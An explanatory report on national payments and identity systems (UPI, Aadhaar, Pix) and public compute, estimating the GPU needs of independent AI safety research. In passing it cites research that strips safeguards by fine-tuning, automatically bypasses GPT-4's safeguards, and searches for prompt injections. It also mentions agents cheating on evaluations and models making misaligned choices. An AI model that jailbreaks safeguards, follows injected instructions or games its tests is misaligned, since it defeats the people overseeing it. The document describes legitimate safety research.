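# Public compute for independent AI safety research: lessons from national payments and identity systems

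## What are digital public infrastructure and public compute?

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) usually means shared digital systems, chiefly for identity, payments and data exchange, on which public bodies and private firms can both build services. Public compute is computing power that governments fund for chosen groups of users, mostly academic researchers. India and Brazil built the best-known examples of DPI after 2009, and their payment systems now carry hundreds of millions of transactions a day. Public compute has a separate history, going back to the supercomputers that governments bought in the late twentieth century for weather forecasting, climate research and national security. Some governments and policy groups now propose treating computing power for artificial intelligence as part of DPI. One group that might benefit is the small number of researchers who study the dangers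 of AI systems without working for the companies that build them.

### Digital public infrastructure

The G20, a group of large economies, gave the term an official meaning in 2023, during India's presidency. In their September declaration, the G20 leaders described DPI as "a set of shared digital systems" that the public and private sectors both build and use, and that can be built on open standards and open-source software. They also called it "an evolving concept". Their digital ministers had agreed on a fuller description the month before, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) reprinted. The ministers said the systems should be secure and interoperable, meaning that different firms' products work together on them, and should give people fair access to services, under laws and rules that encourage competition and respect human rights. Many systems could fit this loose description, so the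 term is easier to understand through the three that people most often mean by it.

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between bank accounts in real time. The country's central bank launched it in 2016, and a not-for-profit company, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), owns and runs it. To pay Bob, Alice opens a payment app on her phone, enters his phone number or scans his QR code, and types the amount and a secret PIN. The app may come from a technology firm such as Google, which holds none of her money. Under NPCI's rules, the firm can take part only through a member bank, which passes Alice's request to NPCI's switch. India Stack, a website that promotes the Indian systems, describes the switch as one server with all the licensed banks connected to it.

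Setu's *UPI 102*, a guide from a payments company, describes what happens next. NPCI forwards the request to the bank where Alice keeps her account. The bank checks the request's digital signature and Alice's PIN, balance and daily limit. If everything passes, it debits her account and reports success. NPCI then looks up where Bob's account is and instructs his bank to credit it. Bob's bank can run its own checks first. Once it reports back, NPCI notifies both apps, again through the banks that connect them. As many as four banks can therefore be involved in one payment, two that hold the money and two that connect the apps.

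UPI is infrastructure because many firms can build on it. A company that obtains NPCI's authorisation and passes its tests may offer its own app, and customers of different apps can pay each other. Cornelli, Frost and colleagues (2024), in *The organisation of digital payments in India*, contrast this with China and Kenya, where dominant private systems drove the spread of digital payments. They attribute much of UPI's growth to the ease of building apps and the absence of fees for end users. According to NPCI figures reported by the news agency IANS in *Festive cheer* (2026), UPI handled 24.72 billion payments in November 2026, which works out at more than 800 million a day. In the first half of the year, it accounted for 86.7% of India's payment transactions by number, IANS reported in *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). Most of these payments are small.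 In March 2024, when UPI's share by number was already above 80%, Cornelli and colleagues put its share by value at 8.7%.

Aadhaar, India's identity system, dates from 2009. A state agency, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), assigns a number to each person who enrols and stores their personal details, fingerprints and iris scans in a central database. To confirm a new customer's identity, a bank takes her Aadhaar number and further evidence. According to UIDAI's *About Authentication*, this evidence can be personal details such as her name, a one-time code sent to her registered phone or e-mail address, or a scan of her finger or iris. The bank encrypts this information and sends it to the database through an intermediary with a secure leased line. UIDAI's software then compares the evidence only with the record under the customer's number.

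The bank gets back a digitally signed yes or no. For some checks, UIDAI explains, the reply includes the customer's recorded details, so the bank doesn't have to collect them on paper. Government departments run the same checks before paying subsidies. The system was handling about 100 million checks a day in September 2026, and UIDAI was preparing it for up to 300 million, as IANS reported in *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

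Brazil's Pix, which began in 2020, does much the same job as UPI, but the central bank both writes the rules and runs the system. A payer opens her bank's app and enters the payee's alias, such as a phone number, tax number or e-mail address. According to a presentation by Duarte (2025), a central bank official, the payee can also generate a QR code or a string of text for her to use. Her bank finds the account behind the alias in a directory kept by the central bank, then sends the payment order to the central bank's Instant Payments System, or SPI. According to the Banco Central do Brasil's *SPI Annual Report*, SPI is the only platform that settles instant payments between different institutions, and it settles each one separately on arrival. The money moves between the banks immediately, and the payee's bank credits the payee. On UPI, the banks settle with one another at cut-off times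 set by NPCI. The trade publication Payment Expert (2026) reports that processing and settlement take under three seconds, and that 148 million people and 16 million companies used Pix in 2025. On 6 November 2026, Pix carried a record 319.7 million transfers. In a statement about the record, quoted in Máximo (2026), the central bank emphasized the importance of Pix as digital public infrastructure.

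A state agency runs Aadhaar, a central bank runs Pix, and NPCI, a company owned by banks, runs UPI. Whether UPI is "public" is disputed in India. According to NPCI's *About Us*, ten banks founded the company with backing from the central bank and the banks' trade association. Today 65 banks and financial technology firms hold its shares, and state-owned banks have always held the majority. Yet NPCI maintains that it is not a public authority under the Right to Information Act, which lets Indian citizens demand official records. The commission that hears such cases agreed in 2019, reasoning that the government itself owns no shares in NPCI and appoints none of its directors. In The India Forum's *To Whom is NPCI Accountable?* (2026), Prashant Reddy T. and Yogesh Byadwal call that ruling poorly reasoned. They point to the state banks' majority, years of government subsidy for payments on NPCI's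 systems, and the finance ministry's announcements on whether merchants will pay charges. Their argument is stronger than the commission's on the facts of ownership and money.

In *Why digital public infrastructures?*, Samdub (2026) raises a different objection. After comparing official documents and proposals from India, Brazil and the European Union, Samdub concludes that the public's own role is missing from all three. This objection would still apply after a ruling against NPCI, because the state can own an entire system without giving the people who depend on it any part in running it.

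### Public compute

The builders of UPI, Aadhaar and Pix mainly share software, data and rules with outsiders. Samdub criticises the standard idea of DPI for overlooking hardware. Public compute, by contrast, gives outsiders access to hardware.

The most important hardware for AI is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images for video games, which requires doing a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. AI models require the same kind of calculation, both to train them (adjusting their millions or billions of internal numbers until they perform well) and to run them afterwards. An ordinary processor, or CPU, is much less efficient at this. ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer for science, contains only CPUs, and some people now think it was the wrong choice because it is poorly suited to AI research.

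The usual unit for granting and pricing this kind of computing power is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU in use for one hour. A researcher who runs an experiment on eight GPUs for a day and a half uses 288 GPU-hours, and nobody else can use those eight chips during that time. The unit is the same for every model of chip, but a recent GPU does far more calculation in an hour than one that is five years old. Two grants of the same number of GPU-hours can therefore differ considerably in the work they allow.

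In *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Davies and Vipra (2025) count a programme as public compute if the government funds access to computing resources for particular groups. This definition is deliberately broad and applies regardless of who owns the machines, who may apply or who is answerable for the result. Davies and Vipra acknowledge that others define "public" more strictly. The Mozilla Foundation asks that public AI create resources open to all and serve needs that the market neglects, and the British think tank Common Wealth argues for public ownership.

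They distinguish four families of programme within their definition. The oldest consists of large general-purpose machines that a government buys and runs for many kinds of science. Their example is the US Department of Energy's supercomputers, which sit in national laboratories and have supported work as varied as weather forecasting and COVID-19 research. Generality is useful when nobody knows which kind of computing will matter in ten years, but it can spread the money too thinly.

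More recently, governments have begun to fund computers built specifically for AI, which rely mainly on GPUs and have support staff who know AI software. Britain's AI Research Resource, which includes a machine called Isambard-AI, is an example. Of the four types of public compute, this is the only one for which Davies and Vipra list AI safety research among the purposes it serves well. Their assessment is an informed judgement about design, based on documents, two roundtables and interviews with more than twenty policymakers and experts. It does not measure what safety researchers have received. They also warn that spending on these machines goes to a very concentrated chip industry.

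A third approach is to link many smaller data centres across a country. China has a city-owned network, while India's Open Cloud Compute is a platform that gives users access to very small, privately owned data centres. Davies and Vipra like this approach as a complement to the others because it lets smaller suppliers take part. They doubt that anyone has shown it can work at national scale with very large investments.

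In the last family, the government owns no machines and helps users buy computing from companies that do. Under the IndiaAI Mission, researchers, non-profit organisations and other approved users choose the chips or cloud service they want, then apply for a subsidy towards the price. Officials don't have to guess which hardware to order, and private suppliers bear some of the risk. But the government has the least control under this model, and much of the subsidy may go to firms that already dominate the market.

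Real programmes mix these approaches. Davies and Vipra put the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource in the second family, but private companies contributed more to it than the federal government did.

### Independent researchers and evaluators

Independent safety researchers study the risks and reliability of AI systems but are not employed or directed by the developers of those systems. They may work at a university, a non-profit organisation or a government institute. An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI model for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour or weak safeguards, for example by checking whether it deceives the people who give it instructions or will help a user make a weapon. Developers' own safety teams also run such tests, often with more equipment, and their findings can be sound. But these teams are not independent, and neither are contractors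 who test what the developer tells them to test.

Some independent AI safety research needs GPUs that the researcher controls. For example, testing whether a model's safeguards survive further training requires training the model further. Outside researchers can do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but only if they have GPUs to train it on.

AI safety researchers can often get computing power most easily from the industry they study. A developer that gives away GPU-hours can choose who receives them and decline to renew a grant after an embarrassing result, and it may learn what a researcher is testing before anyone else does. Even if the developer does none of this, a researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to choose a question less likely to embarrass the developer. Developers' money doesn't make a finding false, but readers of a reassuring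 result cannot easily tell how much of it is due to the model and how much to the funding arrangement.

Researchers who pay the market price for computing time owe the supplier less than those who are given it, but they are still not fully independent. Davies and Vipra report that researchers and smaller organisations depend on the infrastructure of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which develop AI models themselves. Many researchers also cannot afford the market price. The gap in computing power between the largest companies and everyone else draws talented people out of universities and into industry, which, according to Davies and Vipra, weakens independent research and outside assessment. They add that AI safety work may not get done if it does not suit commercial priorities.

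Governments are the obvious other source of money, but they also have AI industries to promote and a stake in what researchers find. Can a publicly governed service give independent researchers and evaluators the computing power they need?

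## How much computing power does independent safety research need?

Independent safety projects vary widely in the computing power they use. Stripping the safeguards from a small open-weight model may take a working day on one GPU. Training a model of the same size from scratch can take most of a week on more than a hundred GPUs. For some tests, researchers don't need their own GPUs, because the model runs on its developer's machines and the researcher pays for each query.

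### What each type of work costs

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model produces its answers from the numbers inside it. A researcher feeds chosen text to an open-weight model, records the values that pass between its layers, and looks for patterns in them, such as one that appears whenever the model states something false. She may then alter those values to see whether the answer changes. Published GPU-hour figures for this work are scarce, but a model's memory requirements set a minimum number of GPUs. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 gigabytes and fits on one GPU. A model with 70 billion occupies 140 gigabytes and needs two of the 80-gigabyte GPUs common in data centres. Some open-weight models have a trillion parameters and would need 25. A small study might need one GPU for a week, or 168 GPU-hours. The same study on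 a trillion-parameter model would need 25 GPUs even if it involved little calculation.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Safety researchers use it to test how easily a safeguard can be removed, or to give a model a known fault and study how the fault arises. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from models' training data, so that an attacker would have no such knowledge to recover. They tested this safeguard by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on that subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

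The original training covered 550 billion tokens and used about 15,632 GPU-hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. At the same speed, the longest attack would take eight or nine GPU-hours. Short runs tend to use chips less efficiently than long ones, so the true figure may be several times higher. A researcher who compares several safeguards also has to repeat the attack on each, but the work still needs little computing power.

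Some questions require training a new model. Researchers cannot remove documents from a finished model's training data, so O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One run used 128 H100s for about five days, which would cost about $39,000 at the hourly price of $2.50 per H100 given in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). But the contract for all the project's training runs came to $476,000, twelve times as much. A budget based on a single successful run will therefore be far too low for a study that compares models.

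Preparing the data also took 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is almost a fifth of the GPU time of a training run, although the filtering required less than 1% as much computation. Part of the filtering ran on CPUs, so the GPUs were presumably idle much of the time. A service that grants GPU-hours would have to count those idle hours too.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, England. Geodesic wanted to know whether models behave worse after training on text about AIs that behave badly. It trained models of the same size on about 500 billion tokens each, including invented documents about well-behaved AIs in the training text for some models and about badly behaved AIs for others. The documents about good behaviour cut the share of misaligned choices in its tests from 45% to 9%. At the speed O'Brien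 and colleagues measured, the four main versions would have taken about 57,000 GPU-hours. Geodesic could not afford to repeat the runs from different random starting points, so it couldn't measure how much of the difference between any two models was due to chance.

Geodesic also tried a design that needs much less compute, adding the documents only during a final billion tokens of training, which would take fewer than 30 GPU-hours. After the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, these models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models trained with the documents throughout. If this result holds for other research questions, a few well-documented base models, trained once and shared, could replace many separate training runs.

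An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Testing an agent can take little compute. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a program that searches for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, e-mail or other material to make an agent work for an attacker. Running the program on all of AgentDojo, a standard set of test scenarios, took 51 GPU-hours.

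Finding out the most that an agent can do takes more computing power. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave agents larger and larger token budgets on a set of hacking tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably do work that takes a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it could do about four hours' work. An evaluator with too little computing power may therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is.

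Evaluators also need to repeat their tests, because an agent may fail at a task once and succeed the next time. METR, a non-profit evaluator, runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At the conversion rate used in *AutoPI*, 800 generated tokens per GPU-second, six attempts at each of 78 hacking tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would take about 8,100 GPU-hours. This estimate is rough, because a large model generates tokens more slowly, but many attempts would finish early, and tokens that a model only reads take less computation than those it writes. Agents that do AI research also need GPUs for their own experiments. One pass through RE-Bench, METR's set of seven such tasks, takes 56 to 336 H100-hours by Hugging Face's count.

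Researchers query closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters, over the internet and pay by the token. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of about $800 in fees to run one agent through the leaderboard's benchmarks.

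The spread around that median is very wide. Hugging Face lists costs of $7.80 to $2,829 for one run of GAIA, a general test of AI assistants, and about $9,500 for PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published research. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of a coding benchmark cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 completed 40% of the tasks, while another that cost $171 completed 42%. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) shows that inconsistent accounting distorts comparisons between agents, so published prices need some care.

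Most of these prices cover a single attempt at each task, which is too little to measure reliability well. Hugging Face cites a test on which agents' success rate could fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when they had to succeed on all eight attempts. Running each task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Researchers can shrink simple question-and-answer benchmarks a hundredfold or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they can shrink agent benchmarks by a factor of about 3.5 at most.

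The table prices every GPU as an H100 at $2.50 an hour.

| Type of work | Example | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a model's inside | One GPU for a week on a 7-billion-parameter model (assumed) | 168 | $420 |
| Fine-tuning | The longest attack on one model, scaled from the training speed of O'Brien and colleagues | 9 | $20 |
| Training from scratch | One 6.9-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs for five days, from O'Brien and colleagues | 15,632 | $39,000 |
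| Agent tests on one's own GPUs | A search for prompt injections, from *AutoPI* | 51 | $130 |
| Agent tests with large budgets | 78 hacking tasks, six attempts each (estimated) | 8,100 | $20,000 |
| Querying closed models | One agent on the leaderboard's benchmarks, from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* | None | $800 |

A public service that offers only time on its own chips could not cover the cost in the last row, so it would not help a researcher who studies closed models, even where the developer permits the research.

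### What academics have

The usual source on academic computing power is *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a small survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions in several countries. About 60% were doctoral students. The questionnaire circulated for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups. The questions covered the computing power one person or project could use, rather than what a whole department owned.

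A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines three out of five or lower. For 41%, the institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which matters for any model too big for a single machine.

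The sample was not random, and people who were short of GPUs may have been more willing to answer. Even a random sample of 50 would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the 85%. The survey is also getting old, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still used it in November 2026 to describe the computing power academics have.

Four GPUs running for five days provide 480 GPU-hours. That is enough for the fine-tuning attack, the search for prompt injections and a small interpretability study, but far too little to train a model from scratch. One of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs would take 163 days on four H100s, and only a tenth of the respondents had access to any H100s. Khandelwal and colleagues found that, with tuned software, four A100s, the previous generation of chip, could train a smaller model of one billion parameters in 18 days.

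Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that a shortage of computing power is pushing academics out of the study of the most important models. They examined 650 notable machine-learning models. Among the quarter that used the most computing power for their time, the share produced by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. They also found that academic-only teams write a smaller share of the papers in fields where abstracts mention computing hardware more often. They expect outside scrutiny to weaken as a result, and recommend public computing power, with priority for research on interpretability, safety and security.

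A survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides contrary evidence. Musser and colleagues first reported it in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the full method. In mid-2022, CSET contacted AI researchers in the United States, using a list of about 27,000 people who had published in leading journals and conferences and 3,900 people in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

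In CSET's survey, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of computing power. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and only about a fifth would first buy computing power. Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours and were similarly worried about the future. Most academics did not see computing resources as a major reason to leave for industry, which is evidence against Davies and Vipra's view that the gap in computing power draws talent out of universities.

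The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Besiroglu and colleagues counted who builds the largest models, which most safety researchers don't need to do. CSET asked people across AI, including robotics and computer vision, what held back their own work, and did so before ChatGPT was released and before long agent tests existed. Researchers who had already given up on questions that needed a lot of computing power would also have had little reason to complain about lacking it. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, describe academics choosing topics to suit the machines they can get.

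The CSET survey itself contains signs of a shortage. About 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they lacked computing power. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to report that their needs had grown faster than their access, and the heaviest users were the most worried. Evaluators who run long agent tests and teams that train models are heavy users, so the survey is weak evidence that they have plenty of computing power. It is fairly good evidence that other things matter more to researchers who work with small models.

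Safety research certainly needs people as well as computing power. METR estimates that the thousand or so runs in one of its evaluations should in theory take about a day. In practice, the process takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and staff have to check whether the agent cheated. METR gives limited capacity as a reason for leaving some models unmeasured, and more GPUs would only partly relieve that limit. Gil and Jha report that graduate students often maintain their groups' machines, which takes time from their research.

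There is little survey evidence about safety researchers in particular. Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* reports that 15% of practitioners named computing and other resources as the biggest obstacle to safety and alignment work, while 30% named the limits of human feedback. Prolific sells human feedback, so its ranking deserves some suspicion.

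### Who fills the gap now

The best-known philanthropic scheme is a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs belonging to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. CAIS offers free time on it for machine-learning safety research, along with staff support. Work on the cluster has produced some influential results, including an automatic method for bypassing the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another team used it to show that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could reduce the share of harmful requests that Meta's Llama 2 refuses to below 1%.

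The cluster is no longer open to every safety researcher. In September 2025, CAIS was taking new outside applications only from people who already held a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The cluster's A100 chips are also ageing. In measurements by Khandelwal and colleagues, eight A100s took 77 days to train a model that eight H100s could train in 32. At that ratio, the cluster's 256 A100s have less computing power than the 128 H100s that O'Brien and colleagues used for one training run.

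Developers mostly donate access to their own models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offered AI access to academics or non-profit researchers as of 19 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of them, and five of those six offered either query credits or subscription seats. These help with the fees for closed models but provide no GPUs for inspecting the internals of open-weight models or retraining them. Universities, a Connecticut consortium and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, the only government scheme in the group, ran the other four.

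Six of the ten programmes did not state how long access would last, which makes it hard to plan a doctoral project around them. Seven published no measure of whether recipients used what they received or what resulted. Lavinda also describes winning a 25-seat workspace from a developer. Her university required approval even for free AI tools, and 18 days after her request she had received only an automatic ticket. One case doesn't show how common such delays are, but a public service could run into the same problem with any university that requires approval for outside tools.

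Some projects combine several sources of support. Geodesic says its experiment was made possible by Cambridge Inference and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which gave it access to Isambard, a publicly funded machine. Such support can enable an excellent study, but other researchers cannot count on getting it.

### An estimate for the whole field

A project that uses eight GPUs continuously for 30 days takes 5,760 GPU-hours. No reliable count of independent safety researchers is available, so the two cases below use assumed headcounts to illustrate what the whole field might need. The figures for GPUs per person come from the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, in which four was typical and 16 was near the top of the range.

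| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 500 | 2,000 |
| GPUs per researcher | 4 | 16 |
| Total GPUs | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| GPU-hours a year at half use | 8.8 million | 140 million |
| Cost at $2.50 per GPU-hour | $22 million | $350 million |

In the low case, each person could run three of the 30-day projects a year, which seems plausible for an active researcher. In the high case, each could run twelve, which would be hard to use up unless many people moved on to training models or running large agent tests. The low case is probably closer to what the field could use soon, although cheap access would change what people try to do. Even the low case is much more than philanthropy provides. At half use, the CAIS cluster supplies about 1.1 million GPU-hours a year, an eighth of the low-case total, and on older chips.

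Researchers would use the service unevenly, which averages don't show. Gil and Jha report that many academic AI projects need a small or medium amount of computing power and a few need a great deal. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the contract for *Deep Ignorance* would buy about 190,000 GPU-hours. Twenty teams with projects of that size would use more than 40% of the low-case total. Each team would also need a hundred or more connected chips at the same time, which a service that gave everyone four chips could not provide.

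The estimate leaves out fees for closed models. If each of the 500 researchers in the low case tested ten agents a year at the median price of $800 each, the fees would total $4 million a year. Eight attempts at every task would raise that to $32 million, more than the GPUs would cost.

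## Does the payments and identity model carry over to computing power?

Even the low estimate of what independent safety researchers could use, about 2,000 GPUs, is far more than philanthropy now provides. Supporters of DPI think countries can widen access to computing power much as India widened access to payments, by getting many separate suppliers to follow common rules. NPCI made instant payments possible by giving India's existing banks a common way to exchange messages, so India didn't have to build a new national bank.

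### The case for the comparison

In *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*, a white paper for the office of India's Principal Scientific Adviser, Jain (2025) argues that India should treat computing power, data and models as shared utilities, so that a university or small company can use them without owning them. The paper does not state the office's formal policy. Jain's starting point is that a few global firms and big cities control most of these resources. India has less than 5% of the world's computing power for AI, while the United States and China together have more than 70%. The main reason to think India could share these resources is its experience with systems that serve hundreds of millions of people.

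Jain proposes starting with directories, registries and common rules for access, and attempting an exchange for computing power only once institutions have more experience. The white paper presents these measures as a complement to building more data centres, and warns that a badly designed access system could create new bottlenecks and shut out smaller institutions.

Larson, Pande and Chatterjee, three consultants at Boston Consulting Group, are more confident. In *Why AI needs digital public infrastructure to deliver for citizens*, which the World Economic Forum published in April 2026, they argue that shared platforms can give innovators and public institutions affordable computing power without putting one body in control of it. They cite India's subsidised GPU pool and a project called Open Cloud Compute as examples but report no results from either.

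### How Open Cloud Compute would work

Open Cloud Compute is a detailed attempt to apply the DPI model to hardware. It comes from people+ai, an initiative of the non-profit EkStep Foundation. Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded EkStep, had earlier led the agency behind Aadhaar. In *Mid-Q1CY24 update for [OCC]*, Rajagopalan, Bhojwani and Lall (2024) describe a network with a directory of suppliers, common interfaces for dealing with them, and certificates showing which are trustworthy.

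The interfaces are modelled on the Beckn protocol, an open set of message formats that lets buyers' and sellers' software do business without a central marketplace. Suppose Alice, a researcher, needs eight GPUs for 30 days. She would enter this in an app, which would send a search request to the suppliers on the network. Each supplier with free capacity would reply with its chips, price and starting date. If every supplier were fully booked, she would receive no offers. Otherwise, she would choose an offer, agree the terms and receive login details. She would then work directly on the supplier's machines, as the network would only carry the messages that led to the deal.

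people+ai hoped that many of the suppliers would be new and small. Mandi, Varadarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Micro is the new mega*, define a micro data centre as one that draws 25 to 300 kilowatts and occupies roughly 800 to 3,000 square feet. They argue that such centres can use cheap land in smaller cities, run largely on solar power and keep working when a big city has a power cut. One in Mysore already runs on rooftop solar panels, although most of its machines are CPUs.

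A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the smallest centres could power 16 GPUs and the largest about 230, before allowing for cooling. That is plenty for fine-tuning and most interpretability work. The largest could also host one of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs, which needed 128 GPUs. Several small centres could not easily share such a run, because GPUs training one model exchange data constantly and need very fast links.

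India had ten or fewer micro data centres in 2024. The supporters' target was 10,000, according to Medial, a news aggregator summarising an Economic Times report. At the sizes Mandi and colleagues propose, 10,000 centres would draw between 250 and 3,000 megawatts in total. Jain puts the capacity of all India's data centres at about 960 megawatts.

### What became of the pilot

EkStep launched Open Cloud Compute on 7 May 2024 as a "UPI moment" for cloud computing, and Nilekani met 24 organisations behind closed doors, according to BloombergQuint's *Nilekani-Backed Open Cloud Compute Could Challenge Big Tech's Data Centre Raj*. Mohanty (2024), in *Compute for India*, counted 24 partners that month, including Oracle, Dell and Tata. But Oracle and a smaller firm, NeevCloud, had given only approval in principle, according to Global Biz Outlook's *The Top Companies Support The Move To Create An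 Open Cloud Compute*.

people+ai set itself a modest goal for 2024, which was to complete more than one transaction between an Indian supplier and a customer. Medial's summary adds that the network wanted three suppliers for a pilot by October.

It is unclear whether the pilot took place. As of December 2025, the timeline on the project's public pages (people+ai, *Open Cloud Compute OCC*) ended in June 2024. In *Understanding interrelationships between AI and digital public infrastructure*, Sengupta, Barbosa and Samdub (2025) still described the network as a plan, and added that attempts to use DPI to support AI had produced few working systems and little evidence of public value. Jain thanks EkStep staff for their contributions to the white paper but never mentions Open Cloud Compute.

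None of these accounts reports a completed transaction. Small pilots often go unreported, so this doesn't prove the project failed, but people+ai would have had good reason to publicise paying customers. Davies and Vipra use Open Cloud Compute as an example of linking small data centres, but it is safer to treat it as an example of a design than of a working system.

The project's own market research shows that attracting customers would be hard. Rajagopalan and colleagues surveyed 35 organisations and interviewed seven companies. Young start-ups said global cloud companies gave them $300,000 to $400,000 in credits, which could last up to three years. The start-ups' engineers preferred ready-made services and didn't want to learn a new system. Indian suppliers often rented out bare clusters, which took three or four engineers to manage.

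Larger start-ups were more interested, because their credits had run out and costs had begun to matter. A few founders were willing to try Indian suppliers but didn't know which were credible. A directory with certificates could help them judge. But the seven interviews covered six software firms and an electronics manufacturer, so they are weak evidence of what a university laboratory would want.

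### Rival goods and queues

When Alice pays Bob over UPI, NPCI and the banks exchange a few short messages, and a moment later the same servers are free to handle another payment. Enough simultaneous payments could overload the servers, but each payment uses very little of their capacity.

A GPU-hour is a rival good, meaning one person's use makes it unavailable to everyone else. Alice's eight GPUs would take 5,760 GPU-hours out of the supply over 30 days. Jain reports that a GPU-hour costs under 100 rupees in India's subsidised pool and more than 200 rupees internationally, but does not distinguish between types of chip. At these prices, Alice's project would cost under 576,000 rupees in the pool and more than 1.15 million internationally.

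People who send money over UPI pay no fee. Banks and NPCI still have to pay for servers, staff and fraud protection, but each payment must cost them a tiny fraction of what a GPU-hour costs. If each of UPI's roughly 25 billion monthly payments cost 100 rupees, the monthly bill would be about 2.5 trillion rupees, roughly 24 times the 103.7 billion rupees that, according to Mohanty, India's cabinet allocated to the entire IndiaAI Mission in 2024.

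This difference in cost affects who holds power over users. NPCI sets rules about who may use UPI, but it never has to decide whether one person's payment is more worthwhile than another's. A service that offers GPU-hours below the market price will attract more requests than it can meet, so someone has to choose between projects. That person could turn down a safety project because it is weak, or because its results might embarrass a company or ministry, and an outsider may struggle to tell which. Charging the full price would avoid the choice, but would exclude the many academics who have no budget for cloud computing.

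Adding users also affects a shared GPU pool differently from a payment system. Sengupta and colleagues cite a standard definition of a network effect, in which people benefit more from a product as more people buy compatible ones. UPI fits this definition well because each new user is someone else the others can pay, whereas new users of a GPU pool of fixed size add to the queue.

Sharing can still make a pool more useful, up to a point. If twenty research groups have four GPUs each, none of them can run a job that needs 64. If they combine their 80 GPUs, they can take turns running such jobs, and one group can use GPUs that another would have left idle. But as more groups join, fewer GPUs sit idle and everyone waits longer. The operator can shorten the queue only by buying more GPUs or turning people away.

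GPU-hours are also less uniform than money. A rupee is worth the same whichever bank holds it, while BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* notes that computing power varies by generation of chip, time and place. An old GPU available in Mysore next month may not be a substitute for eight new ones available in Mumbai tonight. A directory that describes these differences would still not make GPU-hours interchangeable.

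### Ageing and imported chips

A good technical standard can outlast several generations of machines. Banks still use a message format for card payments from 1987. UPI is only ten years old, so nobody knows how long its rules will last, but NPCI and the banks can replace their servers without customers having to learn anything new.

Users of a GPU service are mostly getting hardware. At meetings that Mohanty attended in 2024, some participants worried that the most advanced chips would be obsolete within a few years. That worry is reasonable, since Khandelwal and colleagues found that H100s were more than twice as fast as the previous generation. Old chips remain useful for small experiments, so "obsolete" is too strong a word for much safety research. But if a service never replaced its GPUs, its users would gradually lose the ability to study large models, even if every chip kept running.

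Countries also find it much easier to write payments software than to make advanced chips. Superuser, a publication of a foundation that promotes open-source infrastructure, reported in July 2026 that NPCI had built its systems on open-source software and avoided dependence on a single vendor. India has no similar option for GPUs. Jain reports a government investment of 760 billion rupees in the semiconductor industry, but the first Indian-made chips were to use 28- to 90-nanometre processes. A Taiwanese company makes Nvidia's H100 with a far more advanced 4-nanometre process.

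Dependence on imports makes the supply of chips vulnerable to foreign governments and to Nvidia's prices. It is less of a threat to the independence of research already under way, because a manufacturer doesn't ordinarily see what runs on a GPU it has sold. A cloud company that rents out its machines has much more control. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of Brazil's government cloud, which relies on Google, Oracle, Amazon and Huawei.

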